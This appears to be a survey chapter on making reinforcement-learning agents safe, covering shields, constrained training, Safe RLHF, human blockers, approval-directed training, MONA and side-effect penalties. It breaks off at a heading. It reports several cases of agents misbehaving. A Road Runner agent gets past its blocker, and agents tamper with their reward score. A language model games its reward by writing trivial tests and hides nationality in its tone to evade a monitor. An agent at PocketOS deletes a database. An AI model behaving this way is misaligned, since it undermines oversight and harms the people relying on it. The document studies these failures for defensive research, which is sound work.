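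The shield blocks any action that could lead to an unacceptable outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. It would never let the gripper move fast, whether the risk of a breakage were one in fifty or one in a billion. This works well as long as some action is entirely safe. If moving slowly could also break the gripper, the safe set would be empty and the shield would have no action to allow.

The shield's guarantee holds only if its model includes everything the environment might do. The model can still be crude, and for the tank it needs only the water level and the valve's recent history. But if a damaged valve let in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could flood the room. The proof does not cover this case, because Alshiekh and colleagues count any departure from the model as a win for the shield. At PocketOS, a shield would have allowed the deletion if its model listed the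 volume as part of the staging environment, while a cruder rule against deleting any volume would have stopped it.

A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. If the shield replaces actions, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from each replacement. The program can penalize the agent for choosing the unsafe action, so that the agent learns to avoid it without ever carrying it out, although Alshiekh and colleagues warn that unsafe actions may still remain in the final policy. Alternatively, the program can assign the replacement's reward to the unsafe action, which gives the agent no reason to stop choosing it. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training, because the agent may still choose unsafe actions.

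Blocking actions may also prevent the agent from finding the best policy. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, imagines a wheeled robot with a faulty motor drive that tends to fail after two right turns in a row. A rule against consecutive right turns does little harm to learning, since the robot can reach the same spot by another route and turn right there. A rule that permits a right turn only after two moves up does more harm, because on a small grid the robot could never turn right in the bottom two rows and would never learn what those turns are worth. Chen gives an exact test for whether the agent can still find the best policy under a rule, but it works only if the environment is known and contains no randomness.

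Robots that move continuously cannot rely on a finite list of states. Magliano and colleagues build on a safety layer called ATACOM, which uses the robot's equations of motion to reshape each command so that the robot cannot cross a boundary. The original version also weakened commands that moved the robot away from the boundary, which left it stuck nearby and slowed its learning. Their version reshapes only the commands that bring the robot closer to the boundary. They claim this keeps the original safety guarantee, assuming the model and the constraints are perfect.

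### Limits on robots

Many machines already block dangerous commands. *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) lists motors that monitor their own temperature, joints that stop at the edge of their range, and cleaning robots that turn around at an obstacle. These limits work from the first episode, regardless of what the agent has learned. They are probably the best protection for the robot arm that snaps its own gears, because an engineer knows the safe range of each joint in advance.

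An ordinary agent learns very little from such a refusal. When the system rejects an action, the agent stays in the same state and receives no reward, so Q-learning moves its estimate for the forbidden action $a^-$ towards

$$Q(s,a^-) = 0 + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the forbidden action appears 99% as good as the best one available, so the agent needs a great many rejections to tell the two apart.

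Seurin and colleagues add a second training signal that pushes the value of every rejected action below that of every permitted one, by a margin $m$:

$$Q(s,a^-) < \min_{a\ \text{permitted}} Q(s,a) - m$$

The agent rarely sees the same state twice, so a separate network learns to predict which actions the system would permit. In a test maze, the agent had 15 actions, of which only three worked in any given room. An ordinary deep Q-network reached the exit about 20% of the time and kept repeating forbidden actions. The modified agent took far fewer forbidden actions and succeeded more often, both in the maze and in a text adventure with 46 commands. Most of the rejected commands were pointless, such as picking up a sword that was not there. The experiments show that an agent can learn faster from refusals, but the refusals themselves were what blocked the forbidden actions.

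Engineers also set limits when they train walking robots, which they do mostly in simulation. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* points out that a simulator can directly enforce some hardware limits, such as a motor's maximum torque (turning force), but not others, such as the maximum force of the ground on a foot. The agent has to learn to stay within those.

Kim and colleagues trained controllers for seven robots, six with four legs and one with two, weighing between 11 and 135 kg. They used 11 constraints, including limits on joint angle, speed and torque, and the program could read several of these from the manufacturer's description of the robot. This left only three reward terms. Earlier controllers had used between 6 and 14, and engineers had often spent months balancing them. To move from one robot to another, Kim and colleagues adjusted some limits to the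 robot's size and changed one reward coefficient.

All seven controllers met their limits in simulation by the end of training, but not at the start, because a random policy breaks many limits at once. The program temporarily raised each broken limit to just above the policy's current cost and then tightened it, which is harmless only in a simulator.

Kim and colleagues then recorded about 25 minutes of outdoor walking by one of the real robots. The costs for joint angle, speed and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all well under the limit of 0.025. The joint-angle cost means that joints were outside their chosen range 0.7% of the time, which is about 12,600 readings for 12 joints at 100 control steps a second. The robot was fine, presumably because the chosen ranges stopped short of the point of damage. The same violation rate would be unacceptable if a single violation could break a gear.

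*LoComposition* (2026) trained the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with constraints on its operating limits, with penalties for exceeding them, and with neither. Constraints reduced violations by more than 99% compared with using neither. The robot trained with constraints still occasionally exceeded its torque limit, by up to roughly 2.7 newton-metres, but the one trained with penalties did so about 15 times as often and by up to 37.8 newton-metres. A heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap, but constraints are meant to remove the need to find the right penalty weight.

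Two-legged robots are further behind. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) calls constrained training on humanoid hardware an open challenge, and applies constraints to how smoothly a Unitree G1 moves. In *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) pair a learned policy with a conventional, model-based controller that follows the policy's instructions while enforcing hard limits at run time. Engineers can add new limits after training. The team tested the system on a six-legged robot, on stairs and snowy slopes.

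### Limits on what a language model writes

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the Lagrangian method to a language model. It learned the cost from people, since no manufacturer supplies a safe range for messages. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally trains one reward model on people's overall preferences between pairs of responses. A single preference forces raters to weigh helpfulness against harm when a response is both helpful and harmful, such as a clear, complete answer to a question about how to become a serial killer.

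Dai and colleagues asked raters to judge separately which of two responses was more helpful, which was more harmful, and whether each was safe in all of 14 categories of harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness answers and a cost model, $C$, on the rest. The cost model was trained to give positive scores to harmful responses and negative scores to harmless ones.

They would have liked to require $C \le 0$ for every response to every prompt. Since reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this, they limited the average instead:

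$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(\text{response},\text{prompt})\big] + d \le 0$$

Here $d$ is a safety margin that the designer can increase. This limit is weaker than the gripper's because costs can now be negative. When $d$ is zero, five harmless responses with a cost of −1 each offset one harmful response with a cost of 5.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that they chose partly because it produced both harmful and harmless answers. Training took three rounds, each with new responses, ratings, and reward and cost models. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the current model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers, and added these to the training set. On a separate set of test prompts, the share of responses that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Raters also found the final model more helpful than the original, by a margin equivalent to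 winning about 89% of direct comparisons.

Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, and the middle ones (1 and 2) still did worse than the multiplier. This is consistent with the results for the circling robot, where fixed penalties of 1 and 5 both failed.

The final rate of 2.45% is about one response in 41. Researchers had designed many of the test prompts to provoke harm, so ordinary users would probably have seen fewer bad answers. The method greatly reduced the average rate of bad answers, but it did not prevent the remaining ones, which may include messages that an assistant should never write.

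Later work has tried to tighten the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a 2025 method called HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. This guards against a model meeting its limit on the training sample by luck. A 2026 method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, not just the mean, so a few terrible responses should be harder to offset with many mild ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* also proposes its own method, which leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its answer. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original scheme to models that handle images as well as text.

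### Who writes the cost function

The main objection to constraints is that a designer has to define the cost function. Like a list of penalties, it leaves out any harm the designer forgot, and even a perfectly enforced limit does nothing to prevent that harm.

Safe RLHF suggests that a program can learn the cost function from people's judgements, since people can recognise harm without defining it. The program must ask them about harm specifically. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes an earlier set of such ratings, found no significant correlation between a response's helpfulness score and whether raters had called it safe, so a model that has learned only what people find helpful has little information about what they find harmful.

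The reply depends on people agreeing about harm. Dai and colleagues report that their raters agreed on safety 66.53% of the time, compared with 61.65% when a single question covered everything. That still leaves many cases in which the cost depends on who did the rating. Raters probably disagree less often about the worst outcomes, such as a deleted database, but these figures do not cover those outcomes separately.

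It also assumes that the cost model classifies new cases correctly. In the first round, the cost model correctly classified 95.62% of test responses as safe or unsafe. In the second, after researchers began adding prompts from their attacks, it classified 84.54% correctly. The harder prompts may well explain the drop, and an agent in use will receive prompts that researchers did not anticipate.

Finally, raters need examples of the harm. These are easy to provide in text, because a rater can read a dangerous message that nobody sends. But training a cost model for grippers requires either grippers that have actually broken or a simulator that models the damage realistically.

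## Having people approve or block actions

A person watching the agent can stop a bad action without having described it beforehand, and nobody first has to collect examples of failures, such as broken grippers. Some researchers let an action take effect only if a person allows it. Others train the agent to choose actions a person would approve of, which makes bad actions less likely but does not stop the ones the agent still takes.

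### A gate between the agent and the world

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a small program that sits between the agent and its environment. The program passes states and rewards to the agent and actions to the environment, and a person can change any of them along the way. It works with any learning algorithm because it doesn't use the agent's internals.

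Their example is a grid in which one square is a goal worth +1, a few contain lava and are worth −200, and the rest are worth 0. When the agent tries to step into lava, the person blocks the action. The agent then observes that it is still on the same square and receives a reward of −200, so it learns to avoid the lava without ever falling in. The penalty also avoids a problem with the refusals that Seurin and colleagues studied, which gave no reward and so left a forbidden action looking almost as good as the best one.

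In a grid this small, the program can store each blocked step in a table and block it automatically from then on. After the agent has tried each forbidden step once, the person can stop watching.

The person can work from approximate estimates of each action's return. Suppose the estimates are never wrong by more than $\beta$, and the gate blocks any action whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the highest. The best action always gets through, because its estimate is at most $\beta$ too low and any other action's is at most $\beta$ too high. The gate always blocks an action more than $4\beta$ worse than the best, because its estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the best action's. In the lava grid, where the gap is about 200, the estimates could be wrong by almost 50 and the gate would still work. Abel and colleagues state the $4\beta$ limit for the agent's whole policy, but their proof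 covers only one action at a time. An agent that made the worst permitted choice at every step could lose up to $4\beta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $400\beta$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

They tested the gate on Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, after adding a speed limit for the player's paddle. A program stood in for the person and blocked any action that would break the limit. An agent without the gate, which received a large negative reward for speeding, eventually played almost as well as the gated agent. However, its total return over all 400,000 actions was about five times worse, because it could learn to avoid speeding only by breaking the limit and receiving the negative reward.

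A table doesn't help when the agent almost never meets the same state twice. For such cases, Abel and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the person's decisions and letting it take over once it passes a test on fresh examples. They warn that the person might have to watch for a very long time to collect enough examples, and that the agent will reach new kinds of situations as it learns. Some dangers also need early action, such as when a fast car has to brake well before it reaches an obstacle.

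### Training a blocker to take over

Saunders and colleagues tried this with real overseers. At each step, the overseer sees the current state $s$ and the action $a$ that the agent proposes. If the action is unacceptable, the overseer sends a safe action $a^*$ to the environment instead and replaces the agent's reward with a penalty $r^*$. The program records every pair $(s,a)$ and whether the overseer blocked it. A classifier, the blocker, then learns to reproduce these decisions. When it does well on examples held back from its training, it permanently replaces the overseer.

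The blocker scores each proposed action, and the program blocks any that score above a threshold. A low threshold reduces the miss rate, but it also blocks many harmless actions and can prevent the agent from learning anything. The researchers suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the task.

The experiments used three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked forbidden actions. The researchers then paused to train the blocker, and ran the game at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours with the blocker replacing the person.

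| Game | What the overseers forbade | What the blocker did instead | Result under the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Moved the paddle up | No forbidden events |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | Made the same move without firing | No forbidden events |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Made the agent choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 with no oversight |

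Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand forbidden events in each game, so the blocker made a large difference. It did not slow the agents' learning. In Road Runner, it cut the death rate by a factor of 50, but the agent would still die about 100 times in a million frames of play.

The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on. It stopped every forbidden move by agents with different designs and learning algorithms, and by one that the researchers had trained to enter the forbidden zone. A team could therefore reuse one blocker for each new agent on the same task.

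Saunders and colleagues chose only failures that the overseer could prevent at the last moment, which they call "locally avoidable". In Pong, the overseer only has to move the paddle up. Losing a point in Pong may not be locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would need to be skilled at the game to spot it. The PocketOS deletion was locally avoidable, since refusing the final command would have prevented it. Saunders and colleagues did not test harm that builds up over many harmless-looking steps, which is much harder to block.

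### What happened without the blocker

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that still received the penalty after the overseer left, but whose actions were not blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the highest total reward possible in an episode, so no reward gained by breaking the rule could outweigh it. They could not do this in Space Invaders because the training program clipped every reward to +1 or −1. These agents caused far fewer forbidden events than agents with no oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any game.

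There were two likely reasons why the agents still attempted forbidden actions. They chose their actions partly at random, so they might have picked forbidden ones by chance. They might also have forgotten the danger, as in the experiments of Lipton and colleagues. To test these explanations, the researchers counted how often the blocked Pong agent attempted a forbidden move. It made 0.012 attempts per episode in ordinary training. The rate rose to 0.079 when the randomness was removed and the agent always took the action it rated highest. It fell to 0.003 when the agent kept its random choices but the learning rate was set to zero, so that it stopped changing. The agent made no attempts when both randomness and learning were removed.

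Most of the attempts therefore result from continued learning, with only a few due to random choice. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. A designer could stop training once the agent is good enough, but the agent could not then adapt to anything new. Stopping at the wrong moment would also fix the probability at 0.3. Saunders and colleagues instead leave the blocker on for as long as the agent runs.

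### An agent that got past its blocker

In Road Runner, the player earns points by eating birdseed while running from a coyote. Agents often discover that dying at a precise moment makes them repeat part of the first level, where they can score more than on the second. The blocker therefore had to stop the agent from dying even though dying earned it more reward.

With an early version of the blocker, deaths were rare for most of the training, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the rate of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had started dying in a new way, by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The blocker had probably seen nothing similar in training. The agent could find this behavior through random exploration, without knowing that a blocker existed, and the extra points then reinforced it.

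The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker, then retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Much of the failure therefore came from errors by the overseers, who were researchers with a strong interest in getting the labels right. They found the fault only because the agent had died often enough for someone to look at the videos, which would be too late if a single death were unacceptable.

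### What the watching costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time, $C$, with a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each one that shows a forbidden action, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of forbidden actions the blocker needs to see. In Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120:

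$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

The cost was low because the new agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 110 \text{ days}$$

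of watching without a break, or more than 300 eight-hour working days. The safer the agent already is, then, the longer it takes to train its blocker. This is awkward for outcomes that nobody would accept even once, which should be rare from the start.

Checking the blocker takes time as well. If a blocker catches every one of 120 new attempts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, the overseer would need to see it catch about 3,000 new attempts without a miss. Even at the early Pong rate, collecting and labelling those would take about 110 hours.

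A game with more to explore would take even more of the overseer's time. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can die by walking off a ledge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms that contain ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing this would take a year or more. At 0.8 seconds a frame, it would take two and a half years.

The easiest remedy is to show the overseer more forbidden actions. In Space Invaders, once the overseer had blocked the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it, where it received no penalties. It went many episodes without passing under the other two barriers. The researchers estimated that collecting examples there would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right of the screen. The same idea could work in a simulator, where an agent can look for disasters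 on purpose.

The overseer could also take breaks and return only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region. But a program would have to decide when to call the person back, and it too would have to catch every new danger. Another option is to hold every unfamiliar action until someone has reviewed it. This would suit a coding agent better than a car, which cannot wait for an answer. Slowing down the task may also make the agent learn too slowly to be useful.

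### Training the agent to seek approval

A gate penalises only the actions that it blocks, so the Road Runner agent still gained by getting past it. In 2014 Christiano proposed that the agent should maximise the overseer's rating of its actions. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* explains his idea using an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

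Arthur works from predictions, so Hugh rarely has to rate anything, and one person could oversee many agents. Arthur selects actions by how good they would seem to Hugh, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning selects them by their results. Christiano expects this to make mistakes milder. If Hugh is bored and rates carelessly, the agent will also act carelessly, and somebody will probably notice. By contrast, an agent with a badly chosen goal might pursue it energetically and hide the problem.

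Hugh's ratings should penalize a dangerous mistake much more than an unnecessary precaution. Suppose Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge that it believes has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it expects Hugh to know for certain whether the bridge is sound. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives −1,000 for crossing a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for an unnecessary detour, crossing has an expected rating of about −9, and Arthur takes the detour.

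These numbers are effectively a penalty, and their size is just as hard to choose. Christiano also suggests that Hugh approve a crossing only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe, which requires no number. When the stakes are high, Christiano would have Arthur sometimes consult the real Hugh even if it can predict his answer, in case a confident prediction is wrong.

### When the agent can change its own score

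An agent that maximises approval may find it easier to tamper with its score than to do good work. Suppose the overseer rates the agent's work 1 and rates pressing a certain button 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the overseer enters. In ordinary training, the agent receives a score for each action after taking it. It gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button. The overseer judged the action correctly, but pressing the button changed the score before it reached the agent.

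Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separate the action that the agent takes from the one that the overseer judges. At each step the program draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one of them, $a$, and asks the overseer about the other, $k$. Training then changes the probability of $k$ only:

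$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde{d}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters and $\tilde{d}$ the received score, including any tampering. The update makes $k$ more likely in proportion to its score.

Suppose the agent presses the button half of the time. A question about working then gets a score of 1 or 11, depending on whether the agent pressed the button, averaging 6. A question about pressing the button gets 0 or 10, averaging 5. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so working stays ahead by 1, as in the overseer's true ratings. Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds whenever tampering adds the same amount to the score, whatever the question was about.

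They admit that this condition is too strong for many real situations. For instance, an agent might persuade its overseer that pressing buttons is admirable, which would raise only the score for pressing buttons.

The test used a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The program stored each score as the distance between two blocks on the floor, so the agent could change its score by moving a block. The return counts only the apples. The table includes two learning methods: Q-learning and policy gradient, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

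| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

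Most of the improvement came from using approval at all. The approval agents learned only from the score for the current step, so they had no reason to look for the blocks. They still moved blocks they came across on the way to an apple, and decoupling removed much of that behavior. The 6% in the last row is probably accidental, since that agent gained nothing by moving the blocks.

The approval scores in this experiment came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had trained on the true reward, not from people. Most agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than anyone could rate. Uesato and colleagues cite other work in which agents learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so the amount of feedback needed may come down. Decoupling also makes the overseer's task harder, because the overseer has to judge actions whose effects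 they never see.

In decoupled approval, the agent carries out its own action without asking while the overseer considers a different one, so the overseer can't block what the agent does. Uesato and colleagues compare their method with a stricter one in which a person scores each action before the agent takes it and can refuse it. They consider the stricter method impractical, but unlike decoupled approval, it could prevent a first disaster.

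### Plans that the overseer did not foresee

Tampering takes one step in the button example, but some of the worst behaviour takes several. An early step may look harmless to the overseer and make sense only because of what the agent does later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to stop agents from learning such plans, even when the overseer could not recognise them. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", meaning that the optimisation is short-sighted but the overseer looks ahead.

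In ordinary training, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ at step $i$ that maximises its reward now plus the rewards it expects later:

$$r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

MONA removes the sum. In its place, the overseer gives a score for how useful the action seems for the rest of the task:

$$r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to give this approval without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns each step because the overseer thought the step was a good idea.

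One of their test environments shows why an agent gains nothing from an unforeseen plan. The agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 when a box goes in and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice.

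Suppose the intended route takes 10 moves and the trick takes 30. Without discounting, the intended route earns $1 - 0.10 = 0.90$ and the trick earns $2 - 0.30 = 1.70$, so ordinary training favours the trick. Under MONA, the overseer scores each push by how much the agent could still earn in the intended way. A push towards the hole leaves 9 moves, so it scores $-0.01 + 0.91 = 0.90$. A push towards the camera might leave 11 moves, because the agent has to come back, so it scores $-0.01 + 0.89 = 0.88$. The agent therefore learns to push towards the hole. The reward for the second box does not affect these scores, because the overseer did not expect a second box and later rewards do not count towards earlier moves.

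It was enough that the first move did not look useful to the overseer, who did not have to know about the trick or disapprove of it. A penalty, a cost or a blocker, by contrast, requires somebody to recognise the harm.

The method does not completely rule out the trick. If a box already happened to block the camera, the agent would earn an immediate reward for each box and could learn to take both. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent might find such plans by accident, but they consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for them.

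### Results in three environments

In the experiment with boxes, agents that looked only one step ahead never learned to block the camera, but agents trained over longer horizons did. When the researchers added random errors to the approval scores, agents had to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizon was long enough for agents to do the task well but too short for them to learn to block the camera.

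The other two environments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had two steps each. In the first environment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model checked that each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA-trained model had a lower measured reward but did better on the good tests. Both models were scored the same way at each step, and the only difference was that MONA didn't use the program's reward to train the test-writing step.

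In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than it could have without nationality, yet hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to pass the information on through its tone. Given two applications identical except for nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and the English applicant's with suspicion, then rejected the English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA-trained model scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and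 the swap didn't change its performance.

The monitor may have mattered less than it appears. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results barely changed. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but not that the monitor caused them.

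The researchers chose all three environments because they expected a trick to be available in each. In a fourth environment, they expected ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to collude in auctions, but the agents tried this and then stopped, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent. Language models judged the text and a program scored the boxes, so, as with decoupled approval, no person did the approving.

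### Where approval has to come from

The protection disappears if the overseer's approval depends on the action's outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by giving each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model and using the quality of the copy's decision as the approval score. The model under training again learned to put the applicant's nationality into its tone, because the frozen copy responded to it.

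This is a practical problem, because results are usually easier to collect than judgements. It also means that an unsure overseer cannot be shown the results before judging an action. Seeing the results would help them catch a bad action that looked good, but it would also lead them to reward a plan they do not understand.

MONA does not prevent harm that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that just lists the expected answers, since that needs no preparation. It could also try to persuade the overseer to approve a bad action. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep each step small enough that no single one can do unacceptable damage. That would have been difficult at PocketOS, where one command deleted the database. A person reviewing the agent's commands could have refused that one. MONA might have discouraged the agent from collecting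 stray access tokens beforehand, if its overseers saw no use in them.

### The cap on performance

The main objection to training on approval is that it limits the agent to what its overseer can foresee. Christiano concedes that the quality of Arthur's decisions depends on whichever is less able, Arthur or his overseer, since Arthur acts only on what looks good to both. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts, who recognised only later that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would struggle to find such a move, because nobody would have approved of it in advance. In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) and MONA co-author David Lindner discuss whether this kind of training could produce AI that is smarter than people.

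Christiano answers that the overseer, Hugh, can be much more capable than one person in a hurry. The agent predicts what Hugh would say after hours of thought, with computers and assistants to help him. Hugh could also judge small decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next, and many good small decisions might add up to play far better than his own. Earlier agents could help him judge later ones. The Arbital essay expresses only cautious optimism about this, and lists whether the agent would be useful among its three main concerns.

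Farquhar and colleagues add that people can often judge a plan they could not have produced. They also prove that MONA can improve on an expert. If the approval for each action equals the return that would follow if the expert took over afterwards, the trained agent earns at least as much as the expert in every state, because it picks the action with the highest approval and the expert may not. But the result assumes that the overseer can value every action accurately, which is difficult in an unfamiliar situation, and it applies only to the measured reward.

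An overseer could ask a stronger forecaster to predict how useful each action will be, but this brings back some of the danger. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer might then approve the trick without understanding it.

Farquhar and colleagues accept the rest of the loss. An agent that cannot learn plans its overseer does not understand will miss some excellent plans as well as harmful ones. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, this restriction is a poor choice. In the programming task, the reward was incomplete and the extra reward from ordinary training came from cheating, so nothing of value was lost. They do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought people could still catch and correct. They make an exception when even a low rate of disguised failures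 is intolerable and the designers do not trust their monitor to catch them all.

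## Making the agent cautious in general

Penalties, cost limits and blockers stop only the harm that somebody has foreseen or can recognise. Some researchers therefore try to make the agent cautious by default, so that it changes little in its environment beyond what its task requires, and stops or asks for help when it meets something unfamiliar.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts with the example of a factory robot with a faulty reward. Its designers can correct the reward once they see a mistake, but by then the robot may have broken an expensive machine. The machine could have made many kinds of product, so breaking it interferes with many possible goals, probably including the one the designers had in mind. A robot that stays able to achieve a wide range of goals will therefore usually stay able to achieve the right one, even if nobody has told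 it what that is.

### Measuring side effects

A flat ban on irreversible changes would be too strict. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare an agent that could walk round a vase with one that has to make an omelette. The first should leave the vase alone, but the second can't do its job without breaking eggs. They subtract a penalty from the reward instead, so that a valuable task can still justify some damage:

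$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state is from that baseline, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

Their measure, relative reachability, counts the states that the agent can no longer get to. Write $R(x;y)$ for how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, from 0 (never) to 1 (certainly). The penalty is the average loss over all states:

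$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\ 0\big)$$

Suppose a robot can stand in 20 places, and a vase it can carry is either in one of 9 places or broken. That makes 200 states. Once the vase breaks, the robot can reach only 20 of them, so the penalty is $180/200 = 0.9$.

A simpler measure would check only whether the agent can still return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so a robot that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. Relative reachability does only slightly better in this room. With two such vases, the penalty is 0.9 for breaking one and 0.99 for breaking both, so breaking the second adds only a tenth as much penalty as breaking the first.

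Attainable utility preservation (AUP) looks at goals rather than states. The designer supplies $K$ auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent learns how well it could do on each. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the agent's reward as

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|Q_k(s,a) - Q_k(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

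where $Q_k(s,a)$ is the best return the agent could get on auxiliary goal $k$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing.

Take a robot that earns 1 for reaching a door and loses 0.05 for each move. The direct route takes four moves, one of which pushes a vase off a shelf, and the way round takes six. Without a penalty the direct route earns 0.80 and the way round 0.70, so the vase breaks. Now add four auxiliary goals: put the vase on the table, put flowers in it, stand by the window and press the light switch. Before the push, the robot could earn 0.9 on each. The push reduces the two vase goals to 0 and leaves the others alone, an average change of 0.45. Each ordinary move brings the robot a little nearer to some goals and further from others, for an average change of, say, 0.01. The totals are

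$$\text{direct: } 0.80 - 0.48\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{round: } 0.70 - 0.06\lambda$$

The robot goes round the vase when $\lambda$ is above about 0.24, but above about 11.7 it does best by never moving. The vase survives because two of the four goals happen to require it, though the owner may not care about any of the four.

### What to compare with

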